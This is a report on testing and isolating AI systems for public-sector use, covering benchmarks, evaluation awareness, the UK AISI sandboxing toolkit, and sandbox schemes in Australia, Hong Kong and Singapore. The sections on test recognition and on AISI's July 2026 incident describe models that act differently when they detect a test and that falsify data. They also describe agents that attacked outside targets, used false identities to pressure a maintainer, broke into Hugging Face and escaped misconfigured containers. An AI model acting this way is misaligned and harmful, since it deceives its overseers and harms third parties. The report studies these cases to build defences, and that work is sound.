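No benchmark met all five criteria. Only 1.9% of the papers reported fairness and 20.7% reported cost, while 77.6% reported neither. Eight benchmarks combined linked tasks with public-sector work, in fields such as court administration, logistics and security, but none covered welfare benefits.

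Rystrøm and colleagues support the demand for testing whole processes with two past failures, the Dutch benefits scandal and MIDAS, an automated system in Michigan. Reviews of these failures found too much emphasis on the decision itself and too little on the steps before and after it. A benchmark that tests only whether an agent can decide if an applicant qualifies would repeat this mistake. An agent could apply the rule correctly after copying the wrong income from a form, or reach the right decision and send the letter to an old address.

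The review also illustrates grader error, because a language model classified most of the papers. To check it, the researchers labelled 54 papers themselves. The model classified 27.3% of papers as having a benchmark built from linked tasks, while the researchers classified only 8.8% that way. On a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect agreement, agreement on this criterion was 29.2% between the model and the researchers and 62.6% among the researchers.

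Rystrøm and colleagues argue that the main finding holds because the model generally gave more yes ratings than people did. That is true for three of the criteria, but the model gave fewer on public-sector tasks (15.2% against 23.5%) and slightly fewer on cost, so it may have missed some useful benchmarks. The main finding probably still holds, because only one paper reported both cost and fairness, and the model's ratings agreed well with people's on those two criteria.

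Some of these gaps matter less because an agency can fill them itself. It can measure the cost of any test by running it, and it can compare languages or age groups by writing matching questions for each. Unrealistic tasks are harder to fix. Rystrøm and colleagues accept that general benchmarks still measure useful skills, such as filling in a form in the right format. An agency could use them to choose a model and then write its own tests for the job, as in the heating grant example.

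### Models that recognise tests

All these calculations depend on a model behaving the same way in a test as in real use. Recent models often detect that they are being tested. Evaluators know this mainly because the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, sometimes contains remarks about being evaluated.

Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage before its release in September 2026. At the second-highest reasoning setting, 41.1% of Astra's samples contained remarks about being tested, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At Astra's highest setting the share was 50.6%. Astra otherwise did well. In a simulated research task it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that these low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment (whether its behaviour matches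 what its developers intend), because Astra recognised tests so often and testing lasted only three days.

The trend has continued. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the card reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and similar results on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, since tests become more misleading over time. This isn't certain, because a model can notice a test and still behave as it otherwise would. But the same score is weaker evidence from a model that notices more tests.

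Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes an experiment that removed remarks about evaluation from a model's reasoning. The model then behaved covertly more often, so part of its good behaviour seems to have depended on knowing about the test.

A clean result can be much less informative if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises half of 300 tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 150 then provide information about its behaviour in real use, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 1% to 2%. If it recognises 90% of the tests, only 30 count and the limit is 9.5%. If it recognises all of them, running more tests of the same kind doesn't help.

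A model that recognises a test can also look worse than it is, because it may be careless if it believes nothing is real. AISI encountered this problem when it gave GPT-6 Astra simulated security exercises. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it rightly believes the targets are fake, the result is weaker evidence of real danger. However, AISI notes that in earlier incidents, other companies' models called parts of their environment simulated when they were real, and then acted outside their limits. A model's belief that it is being tested therefore doesn't guarantee that its actions are harmless.

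A model may notice a test without mentioning it in its chain of thought, so counting such mentions is an imperfect measure of test awareness. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being evaluated in 16% of Apollo's samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo warned that the lower figure could mean that the model noticed fewer tests or that its awareness had become less visible. The 43% differs from the 27.7% that Apollo later reported for GPT-5.5, so these rates are hard to compare unless the tests and settings are the same.

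### How evaluators have responded

One response is to make tests more like real use. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models. It cut each conversation off partway and had Astra write the next turn, while another model simulated the replies from Astra's tools. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. To check the realism, OpenAI showed a judge model the original and simulated versions of each task and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated version as the real one 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

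Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of an evaluation fairly often, in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. OpenAI considers the judge's 42.6% more informative than the comparison with the original conversations, because several different models had produced those. It also repeated the analysis without the tasks in which either model had expressed suspicion, and Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags. This check is useful, but it can't exclude tasks in which a model was suspicious and didn't write it down.

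Evaluators also look at whether a model acts on what it notices. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. OpenAI considers this broader than evaluation awareness, because a model can think about its grader without having decided whether it is being tested. It separately counts cases where this reasoning seems to lead to the model's behaviour and would undermine the meaning of the result. It suggests treating evaluations with a lot of metagaming like exam questions the model has already seen in training.

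Critics think OpenAI's conclusions should have been more cautious. One test gave models extremely hard security problems with a forbidden shortcut available. GPT-5.6 Sol went for the shortcut in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and GPT-6 Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that the situation was contrived and that Astra reasoned about its grading in at least half of the runs. According to OpenAI, most of this reasoning concerned whether the task was deliberately impossible, which is different from recognizing the shortcut as a trap. But six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of the limits of such tests, one of which is that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

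For a benefits chatbot, test recognition is probably a smaller problem than unrepresentative questions or a poor grader. Ordinary test questions about a heating grant look much like real ones, and a chatbot has little reason to answer them differently. An agency can also use OpenAI's method on a small scale by taking questions people have already asked, removing personal details and putting them to each new version of the chatbot before release.

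The problem is most serious in tests for rare and dangerous behaviour, where the situation itself can reveal to the model that it is being tested. In a June 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) warned that much less undesirable behaviour in future models could be a reason for more concern, because the models might have learned to evade detection. METR says ordinary testing before release can't rule that out, because doing so would take deep access to the developer's internal systems. A ministry that rents a commercial model has no such access, so it can't rule out evasion with Litmus or Inspect.

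## The UK's toolkit for isolating AI agents under test

Testing an agent is riskier than testing a chatbot because the agent's commands really run, while a chatbot that fails a test only gives a bad answer that no real user sees. An agent asked to free up disk space might delete the tester's own files, and one asked to probe a practice network might attack a real one. The tester can't take away the agent's tools, since the test is meant to show what the agent can do with them.

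In August 2025 AISI released the Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit, a set of free plugins for Inspect with guidance on choosing between them. AISI had found existing sandboxes too limited for its tests. Some, for example, could run Python code safely but didn't let the agent use the internet or a file system. It is hard to predict which tools an agent will need, how well it will use them and whether it will pursue goals that nobody gave it. AISI's main concern at the time was accidental damage.

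### What runs inside the sandbox

The model and Inspect stay outside the sandbox, and only the commands that the agent requests run inside it. Inspect's manual, AISI's *Sandboxing*, includes a tiny test in which an agent has to say whether its directory contains a file called bar.txt. It works like this:

1. Inspect creates a new sandbox and copies bar.txt into it.
2. Inspect sends the model the question and a description of a tool that lists files.
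3. The model replies with a tool call.
4. Inspect runs the tool, which sends an ordinary command into the sandbox.
5. The sandbox returns the list of files, and Inspect passes it to the model.
6. The model answers, and Inspect marks the answer and deletes the sandbox.

Each question gets its own sandbox, so any damage an agent does to one doesn't carry over to the next question. The correct answers, the log and the key to the model provider's service can all stay outside the sandbox, where the agent's commands can't reach them.

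A sandbox isolates only the work that a tool sends into it, while the tool's own code runs outside, as part of Inspect. Inspect's web search tool doesn't use the sandbox, so an agent with that tool can search the web even if its sandbox has no network connection. A programmer who writes a custom tool can create the same gap by accident. AISI also warns that a future agent might try to attack Inspect from inside the sandbox.

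### Containers and virtual machines

The toolkit isolates agents with containers, virtual machines or both. These differ in how they use the kernel, the core part of an operating system that gives programs access to memory, files and the processor.

A container holds a program and the files it needs. The program can access only its own files and processes, but it shares the host machine's kernel. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel, so a program that takes over that kernel must still get past the software running the virtual machine to reach the host. Catalyst Cloud's *Security* explains that containers therefore use fewer resources but are less secure.

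Testers can also put a container inside a virtual machine. The University of Cambridge describes such a setup for agents that write code. The agent can use one project's files, create its own containers and connect to the parts of the network the rules permit. It can't reach the host's other files or running programs, or any passwords the user hasn't deliberately passed in.

Like stacked filters, a second barrier adds the most protection when it fails for different reasons than the first. For example, a virtual machine can still protect the host if the container's software has a flaw. But neither barrier stops the agent from misusing a real password that the tester has given it.

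### The three plugins

| Plugin | What it runs | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Docker Compose | One or more containers, usually on a single machine | Getting started, and tests that need several containers |
| Kubernetes | Containers across a group of machines, started and stopped as needed | Complex environments and large numbers of tests |
| Proxmox | Virtual machines | High-risk tests that need strong isolation |

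Docker and Kubernetes are widely used programs for running containers, and Proxmox manages virtual machines. With Docker Compose, a tester lists the containers in a text file. A security test might have one container for the agent and another for the computer the agent has to investigate.

The main reason to move from Docker to Kubernetes is scale. How well Kubernetes isolates an agent depends on how the operator runs the containers. Catalyst Cloud describes two tools that strengthen this isolation, Kata Containers, which runs each container in a small virtual machine, and gVisor, which intercepts a container's requests to the host's kernel. AISI designed its Kubernetes plugin around its own systems and warns that other organisations may have to adapt it.

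Moving to Proxmox takes more work because the tester has to describe the environment again. The Docker and Kubernetes plugins both accept Docker's configuration files, but AISI lists Proxmox as incompatible with those files. The extra work could tempt a busy team to keep a risky test in containers.

### The protocol's three axes

The toolkit comes with a protocol for deciding how much isolation a test needs. AISI divides the decision into three axes:

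- Tooling covers which tools the agent gets and whether it can run code.
- Host covers how well the sandbox protects the machine it runs on.
- Network covers which outside systems the agent can reach, including the internet.

A strict setting on one axis doesn't make up for a loose one on another. A virtual machine protects the tester's computer, but if it has an open internet connection, the agent can still attack someone else's website. AISI wants the technical lead and the senior person responsible to make the decision together for each test, so that somebody with authority accepts the remaining risk.

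Two invented tests show how the choices differ. In the first, an agent has to fix a fault in a short program that calculates library fines. In the second, an agent has to find a protected file in a simulated company network, and the model's developer has switched off the filters that normally block hacking. These settings would be reasonable:

| Axis | Coding test | Security test |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling | Edit files and run Python | Run any command, with security programs already installed, but no web search and no real passwords |
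| Host | A Docker container with limited memory and no write access to the host | Proxmox virtual machines on computers that hold no other data |
| Network | None | Connections between the simulated machines only |

### Setting up the coding test

The likely accidents in the coding test are small. The agent might delete every file in its container, but Inspect deletes the container after the test anyway. The agent might also write a program that never stops, which memory and time limits deal with. To keep the agent from copying the answers, the team can leave the tests that check the repaired program outside the sandbox until the agent has finished.

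The configuration file might look like this:

```yaml
services:
  default:
    image: python:3.12-bookworm
    command: tail -f /dev/null
    mem_limit: 0.5gb
    network_mode: none
```

The last line is easy to forget. If the team provides no such configuration file, Inspect creates one that turns the network off. But a team's own file replaces Inspect's completely, and Docker allows internet connections by default. A team that wrote a file just to limit memory could therefore put the agent online without noticing.

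Other defaults are safer. Inspect doesn't let a container write to folders on the host unless the tester explicitly permits it. Without that rule, an agent might change the configuration for the next test and give itself more freedom. But Inspect also keeps only the last 10 megabytes of a command's output by default and doesn't report an error, so an automatic scorer could miss the beginning of a very long result and give the wrong mark.

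### Setting up the security test

The security test needs a wide choice of tools because a restricted agent might look less dangerous than it is. The team may also underestimate the model if they test it without internet access, since a human attacker could look things up and download programs. But internet access creates risks for outsiders, who haven't agreed to take part.

As a compromise, the team can preinstall the programs and manuals that the agent is likely to need. If the agent needs a particular website, the team can allow only that address. METR does this on Hawk, its platform for running Inspect evaluations, where testers have to name each permitted host exactly and can't use a pattern that covers a whole family of addresses.

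The team should also check that the agent can solve the task as intended, since an impossible task encourages it to look for other ways. The instructions should state what is off limits, though they can't replace network restrictions.

### The Engineering Playbook and the record of model calls

In June 2026 AISI published its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the systems that support its tests, with open-source code for some of those systems. The Playbook has five layers: Evaluate, Isolate, Connect, Run and Scale. Evaluate covers Inspect, Run covers the computers and data that researchers work with, and Scale covers the hosting of very large models. Isolate covers running tests safely and follows the sandboxing protocol's principle that containment should match the risk.

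The Connect layer is a managed gateway that passes requests from researchers' programs to several models, from companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Because the calls go through one place, the organisation can audit them and control their cost. For example, it can find out which project called a model thousands of times overnight.

A gateway also helps keep API keys away from agents. On METR's platform, a trusted program outside the sandbox makes all the calls to models. It identifies itself to the gateway with a short-lived pass and never handles the model company's key. AISI used a related method in an experiment where the agent's program ran inside the sandbox. According to AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, that program had only dummy keys and sent its requests to the models through an internal proxy.

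Inspect's log covers one evaluation, while a gateway's record can cover all the evaluations in an organisation. Neither necessarily shows everything an agent has done. If a model writes a program and runs it in the sandbox, the model's reply contains the program, but any data the program then sends over the network doesn't pass through the gateway. The organisation has to monitor the network separately to see that data.

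The evaluator Apollo Research replaced its own evaluation software with Inspect after a three-month trial, partly because Inspect's secure sandboxes would have taken months to build. This is good evidence that the toolkit saves work, though it doesn't show how secure the sandboxes are.

### AISI's own incident in July 2026

The best evidence on the limits of isolation comes from an accident at AISI. Its *Incident Report* describes a security test that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. The agents worked in virtual machines, but AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the model companies' filters against hacking. In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions in total against real people and organisations outside the task. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer. The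 maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real harm.

No agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. The sandbox protected the host, as intended, but the open network left other people's systems exposed.

AISI stresses that the great majority of runs went as intended. The problem was concentrated in Anthropic's Mythos 5, which accounted for 17 of the 19 actions and, by AISI's figures, nine of the 10 affected runs. That is about a fifth of its 43 runs, compared with one of 35 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 runs with the other five models. These rates may not apply elsewhere, partly because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task within the rules.

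The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Nobody had set up real-time monitoring of the evaluation, which could have flagged or blocked the actions sooner. AISI also admits it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and didn't reconsider it quickly enough as models improved.

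AISI paused its riskiest security tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most of its evaluation work at the end of September, after tightening internet controls, adding real-time monitoring and reviewing how it designs tests. Internet access now needs a specific justification.

Also in July 2026, an agent running on OpenAI models left the company's test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, as Stokel-Walker reported in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (2026). The incident did not involve the UK toolkit.

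### What isolation can guarantee

A sandbox with no network connection, no shared folders and no real passwords puts a firm limit on the damage an agent can do. If the isolation software has no exploitable flaw, the agent's commands can't reach anything outside the sandbox, whatever the agent intends. Safety training and instructions can't guarantee this, because they work only if the model follows them. The sandbox's guarantee doesn't cover tools that run outside it or anything people later copy out.

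Isolation also depends on correct configuration. In *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* (March 2026), AISI reported that advanced models, when told to try, often escaped from containers with common configuration mistakes, but that none succeeded in the hardest cases. Inspect checks that Docker is recent enough to have the features Inspect needs, but not whether the operator has installed the latest security updates.

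Even experts make configuration mistakes. In a two-week exercise, AISI used AI models to look for faults in a copy of its own research platform. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports several serious ones, including one that gave an ordinary user access to other people's work and data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150 in computing costs, so other organisations could afford a similar check. AISI has fixed the faults.

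The exercise also tested AISI's monitoring. A basic commercial alarm system flagged none of the agents' activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of it. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026), Verma argues that laboratories moved quickly to lock down their test environments after the summer's incidents, but that their ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept up with what AI can do. AISI's incident supports the point about detection, since its monitoring took three days to raise an alarm. According to Stokel-Walker, OpenAI now monitors an agent's whole series of actions instead of assessing each step alone. This makes sense because steps such as creating an account or sending a message can each look harmless when their purpose isn't known.

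An alarm is useful only if somebody can act on it. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, advises organisations to rehearse an emergency shutdown and to give agents short-lived passwords that staff can quickly cancel. It also warns against relying only on instructions to the model or its built-in safeguards.

An agent can also recognise a test despite the isolation. In AISI's experiment with dummy keys, the researchers asked the agent to find out where it was. It identified AISI, worked out an employee's full name, pieced together a history of some of the institute's research and concluded that it was in a test. Removing more clues may not help, because an unusually empty environment can itself suggest a test. Results are less reliable when a model recognises the test, so a safe sandbox can make them less reliable.

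Agents also need stronger isolation as models improve. AISI found that larger models, and models given more computing time, were better at escaping containers. A sandbox that was adequate for last year's model may therefore be too weak for this year's. AISI has published most of its container test so that others can repeat it with newer models. It runs each container inside a secure virtual machine, so an agent that escapes the container is still confined to the virtual machine.

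## Development sandboxes in Australia and Hong Kong

Australia's GovAI Hosting is a fuller workspace than AIKosh's development environment. It limits the data that an early prototype can use, whereas AISI's sandboxes limit what an agent's commands can reach. Hong Kong's scheme relies more on supervision.

### GovAI Hosting and its separate gateway

Australia's Department of Finance runs GovAI, whose Hosting service gives each agency an isolated account with Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services (AWS) or both, with basic security settings already in place. The agency's staff then build and operate the application. According to GovAI, the Azure models include OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 and some open models. AWS offers Anthropic's Claude, Amazon's Nova, and models from Cohere and Stability AI. The accounts have no unrestricted internet access, and the platform logs administrative actions.

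GovAI's *What is the Model Brokerage service?* describes the gateway, a separate service that saves agencies from negotiating a contract with each AI company. An agency receives a secret key and registers the internet addresses of its application. The application sends the key and a message to the gateway, which checks them, passes the message to the chosen model and returns the reply.

| | What the gateway handles | What it leaves to the agency |
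|---|---|---|
| Logging | Time, model and length of each exchange | The wording of messages and replies, unless the agency requests more logging |
| Limiting | Which models an application may use | What the application uses them for |
| Blocking | Requests without a valid key or from an unregistered address | Harmful, false or off-topic text |

GovAI advertises "full logging of all API calls", but by default the log omits the text of messages. If a chatbot gave a pensioner wrong advice, the log would show when it replied and how long the reply was, but not what it told her. Omitting the text protects privacy by avoiding another copy of every sensitive message, but an agency that wants to investigate mistakes has to arrange its own records. Agencies can also use Hosting without the gateway. The gateway can't log or block calls that an application makes directly to a model in its own cloud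 account.

Agencies are responsible for filtering content in both services. They could add Amazon's or Microsoft's filter, but a team in a hurry could launch without one. Singapore's PlatformAI avoids this by including Sentinel's filters by default.

iTnews' *Fed gov boosts GovAI with models from Google, Nvidia and more* reports that the department has added Google's Gemma, Nvidia's Nemotron and Writer's Palmyra to the gateway, which already offered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. Models hosted in Australia are the default. An agency can request one hosted abroad only after a risk assessment and with extra controls. This default keeps data in the country but can delay access to new models, as GovAI acknowledges. Its page still features GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

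### The two environments and the security assessment

GovAI Hosting separates early experiments from tests with real data:

| | Sandbox | Test/Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Synthetic and public only | Up to Official: Sensitive |
| Purpose | Quick experiments and prototypes | Tests with real data and users before launch |
| Approval | Agreement with GovAI | Also an Authority to Operate from the agency |
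| Status on GovAI's page | Available on Azure, in pilot on AWS | Security assessment "in progress (2026)" |

Official: Sensitive is the Australian label for information, such as many personal records, whose release could do limited damage. An Authority to Operate is an agency's formal decision to accept the security risks of running a system.

The assessment is part of the Infosec Registered Assessors Program (IRAP), in which independent assessors check a system against the government's security standards. There appears to be no announcement that the assessment of Test/Pilot has finished, so its last known status is "in progress". GovAI describes the gateway's infrastructure as already assessed and suitable for data at the higher PROTECTED level, but that doesn't mean Hosting has been assessed too.

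An IRAP assessment, even when finished, is not an accreditation, certification or endorsement of a system's security, according to iTnews' *Google Cloud, Workspace can now carry protected Australian govt data*. The agency still has to judge whether the remaining risks are acceptable for its own data.

### One project from sandbox to live use

GovAI has built a demonstration app that gives staff a first impression of grant applications, according to iTnews' *Gov quietly launches onshore instance of GPT-4o for APS*. Suppose an agency wants a similar assistant that summarises each application and extracts the amount requested. GovAI's published process would take it through these steps:

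| Step | Main check | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Is the use low-risk, and does the agency have the necessary skills? | The agency describes the project and GovAI reviews it |
| Agreement | Does the agency accept the terms? | A senior executive at the agency signs |
| Sandbox | Does the idea work on invented applications and public grant rules? | The agency's technical team |
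| Test/Pilot | Is the system secure, ethical and useful with real applications? | The agency, which also grants the Authority to Operate |
| Live use | Does the final system meet privacy, security and AI rules, with suitable guardrails? | The agency |

GovAI says it sets up the account within five business days of the agreement. This is much faster than a normal purchase and security review, and the data restriction makes that speed reasonable. The agency can find out whether the assistant is worth building before going through months of approvals.

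GovAI's review comes before the assistant exists, so it can't cover how well the assistant works. GovAI doesn't publish a required error rate or a test that the assistant must pass to move from one environment to the next. The agency has to set its own standard, for example with an evaluation in Inspect. It also has to host the finished system elsewhere, because GovAI presents Hosting as a place for prototypes. The live assistant could still reach its models through the gateway.

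The low-risk rating can also go out of date. An assistant that summarises applications for staff may well be low-risk, but one that rejects applications by itself probably isn't. If the agency later gives the assistant that power, somebody has to notice that the original rating no longer applies.

### What synthetic data can hide

If the grant assistant leaks data in the sandbox, it exposes only invented applicants and public documents. This protection doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. But testing the assistant on invented applications shows only how it handles the situations their writers thought to include.

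Suppose the team writes synthetic applications that are mostly tidy typed forms. Real applicants also send scans, and some revise their budget and leave two different amounts on the form. The assistant's accuracy in extracting the right amount depends on the kind of form:

| Kind of form | Correct amounts | Share of synthetic forms | Share of real forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 98% | 90% | 65% |
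| Scanned | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| Two different amounts | 50% | 0% | 5% |

On the synthetic forms, the assistant's overall accuracy is:

0.90 × 98% + 0.10 × 80% = 96.2%

On the real forms it is:

0.65 × 98% + 0.30 × 80% + 0.05 × 50% = 90.2%

In a funding round with 2,000 applications, the team would expect 76 wrong amounts and get 196. The difference comes entirely from the mix of forms, because the model and its accuracy on each kind of form haven't changed.

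The team can correct part of this without showing the model any real records. Staff who handle the applications can count how many are scans. If the team weights its synthetic results to match, with 30% scans and 70% typed forms, it gets an accuracy of 92.6% and expects 148 errors. This estimate still leaves out 48 errors, because no one thought to create a synthetic form with two amounts.

A test on 200 real applications would reveal the problem. The team would find about 20 errors, enough to conclude that the true error rate is probably between 6% and 15%, well above the 3.8% from the sandbox. Reading those 20 applications would also show what went wrong. A leak would expose 200 applicants instead of 2,000, and the team could reduce the harm further by removing names and addresses, which the assistant doesn't need in order to find the amount.

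The restriction barely affects some projects. GovAI's own beta chatbot, the GovAI Hosting Assistant, answers questions only from GovAI's documentation and needs no personal records in live use. Results from testing it on the same documents should therefore carry over well if the test questions resemble real ones.

Synthetic data isn't always safe to share. According to guidance from the Digital Health CRC, an Australian research organisation, synthetic health data can still count as data about identifiable people. A generator that imitates real records too closely may reproduce details of a real patient. More realistic synthetic data can therefore improve a test but weaken patients' privacy.

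### Hong Kong's supervised trials

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which regulates the city's banks, launched its GenA.I. Sandbox with the technology hub Cyberport in August 2024. The sandbox offers free computing power, partly because checking a system's accuracy, consistency and explanations takes heavy processing, according to HKMA's *Transformation of Hong Kong's Banking Sector under "Fintech 2025"*. HKMA also found that 75% of surveyed banks had integrated AI into their operations, up from 59% in 2022.

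A bank applies by submitting a design and a risk assessment. The 2026 rules of the HKMA, SFC, IA and MPFA opened the scheme to insurers and other financial firms. They require every project to include safety measures such as bias detection and monitoring of the AI's output. Projects that test a wide range of safeguards get priority. A trial usually lasts six to eight months, including preparation, and ends with a report to the regulator.

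Hong Kong's sandbox has looser data rules than Australia's. Its regulators encourage firms to mask sensitive details and to use public, anonymised or synthetic data where appropriate, but they also want firms to train and test models under realistic conditions. A bank may therefore find problems that appear only with real records, but it depends more on Cyberport's security and its own masking to protect those records. In return, the bank can hear a supervisor's objections before paying for a full launch.

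The scheme has grown with each round:

| Round | Announced | Proposals | Projects chosen | Institutions | Technology partners | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cohort | December 2024 | Over 40 | 15 | 10 | 4 | HKMA report in October 2025 |
| Second cohort | October 2025 | Over 60 | 27 | 20 | 14 | Tests finished by October 2026 |
| Sandbox++ | August 2026 | Nearly 100 | 36 | 30 | 27 | Trials due to start in late 2026 |

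### Safeguards and results in the first cohort

The fullest account of the trials is HKMA's *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* (2025). Some banks protected customers' data by replacing account numbers with random codes and keeping the key outside the model. To counter hallucinations, banks had chatbots cite the document and paragraph behind an answer, and one bank reduced the randomness of its model's replies. Banks also tried careful instructions, such as telling the model to use only the supplied text, but generally found that they had to combine these with document search or further training to get consistently good answers.

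One bank used a model to decide whether information found in a background check referred to its customer or someone else. The model could answer "not sure", but it used that answer badly because it had seen few ambiguous cases in training. The bank added a threshold for uncertainty and sent the doubtful cases to compliance staff, whose decisions helped improve the model. Another bank tested its chatbot for bias with pairs of questions that differed only in a detail such as the customer's age or gender. It assessed more than 500 results, but HKMA doesn't report how large the differences were.

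Most of the published results concern efficiency. Banks cut the time to prepare reports on suspicious transactions by 30–80%, and processing one type of memo took about five minutes instead of a day. Users rated 86% of outputs favourably, but a user can like a fluent report without noticing a wrong figure. The HKMA recommends measuring how often a chatbot hallucinates, but does not report this rate for any of the 15 projects.

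The strongest-looking result has the same weakness. A bank trained a model on 1,000 sample narratives to write suspicious transaction reports. Its scores on BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how closely a text matches one written by a person, rose from below 0.02 to above 0.86 out of 1. Scores that high are rare for free text, so the reports probably follow a fixed template. Because the measures mostly count shared words and phrases, a report could still score well if it named the wrong account, which would be a serious error for an investigator.

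Hang Seng Bank's trial also illustrates the limits of synthetic data. The bank tested a system for fraud investigations on invented cases that contained no real personal data. More than 90% of the information it extracted matched the reference answers, according to *恒生兩個用例入選金管局GenA.I.沙盒++*, an article in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞. Real cases may be messier, so the system could be less accurate on them. Even on the invented cases, 90% accuracy could leave many mistakes. If each case has ten items and the system gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, only about 35% of cases are completely correct.

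### Agents and AI that checks AI

The second cohort focused more on agents than the first. According to 卢 (2026), in *香港金管局出台AI监管框架 推动银行业负责任运用AI*, more than 60% of its projects explored them, and HKMA described the technical test results as positive. HKMA has not yet published a full report like the one on the first cohort, so most of the detail comes from the banks.

Ping An Digital Bank, for example, tested a system that checks customers' selfies for deepfakes and reported an accuracy of over 96% (LiveNews.co.nz's *Ping An Digital Bank Completes HKMA’s Second GenA.I. Sandbox Cohort* (2026)). The bank doesn't give the system's recall (the share of deepfakes it catches) or its false alarm rate. If nearly all selfies are genuine, even a low false alarm rate could mean that the system flags more genuine selfies than deepfakes.

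HKMA also encourages "A.I. vs. A.I.", in which one AI system checks another. In the new round, Hang Seng will test an AI reviewer that reads a chatbot's draft before the customer sees it, much like the output check in GOV.UK Chat. HKMA says other projects will test whether AI can supervise an agent's actions during payments or insurance claims. Yang found that AI judges often miss the same harmful actions, which is a reason to measure how well the reviewer and the chatbot work together.

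### What taking part certifies

A place in Australia's sandbox shows that GovAI accepted the project as low-risk and that a senior official signed an agreement. It isn't evidence that the model gives correct answers, refuses harmful requests or treats people fairly. An Authority to Operate provides more assurance, because someone at the agency has accepted the security risks of a particular system, but that system could still give bad advice even if it is secure.

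Outside listings don't fill this gap. *GovAI Solutions Environment*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, has a "validation score" of 4 out of 5. But the accompanying analysis relies on descriptions of the service, and the OECD states that it doesn't vet or endorse the tools it lists.

In Hong Kong, regulators choose projects largely for their novelty, complexity and likely value to the industry. They choose before the trial, so admission doesn't reflect its results. Completing the trial shows that the bank tested its system in a controlled setting and reported to its supervisor. But the published rules set no pass mark for the system's behaviour, and a bank that wants to launch the system must still follow its normal procedures for new technology. Before relying on the trial, a customer or another bank would need to know what it measured, on what data, and whether the live system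 still uses the same model.

HKMA has begun to add guidance for the stage after the sandbox. In October 2026 it published a framework for banks' use of AI based on accountability, resilience and trust, according to Compliance Week's *Hong Kong regulator sets accountability, resilience, trust rules for bank AI* (2026). It is also working with the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority and the Saudi central bank on a toolkit to help banks and regulators judge whether a particular use of AI is reliable. The partners planned to test a prototype in the last quarter of 2026 and hoped to release the toolkit in early 2027, according to 香港中通社's *香港金管局參與開發AI工具包 料明年推出* (2026).

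## Singapore's limits on what government AI agents may do

Hong Kong's banks test agents in supervised trials before launch. Singapore wants to give agents to ordinary civil servants, so it also needs limits that work in everyday use. GovTech is building some of these limits into the AI Assistant Desk, a suite of tools that should give each of the country's 150,000 public officers a secure personal assistant.

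The Star's *Singapore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers* (2026) describes the main safeguards:

- A register tracks who owns each agent and what the agent does.
- Rules on actions could bar agents from deleting files or emailing outside recipients, and could cap the number of recipients to reduce spam.
- Automated checks look for offensive language in prompts and in the AI's output.

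GovInsider presents the bans and the cap as settled, but The Star lists them only as measures the suite "could include". GovTech does not appear to have published the rules. Its chief executive, Goh Wei Boon, calls them customisable, so they may differ between agencies. He also says the security layer stays the same when GovTech adds or replaces an outside company's AI tool.

In June 2026 some officers were testing the suite, and GovTech planned a wider rollout for later in the year. On 4 November Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, told parliament that GovTech was still developing the register, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026). There appears to be no announcement that the wider rollout has begun, and no published results from the trial.

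### What a register of agents can do

Singapore's public healthcare workers built more than 12,000 AI agents on one platform in the months after its introduction in June, according to GovInsider's *Singapore's public healthcare workers can now build their own AI agents*. With so many agents, an organisation can lose track of which ones are still running and who looks after them. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's guidance for organisations that use agents, calls this "agent sprawl".

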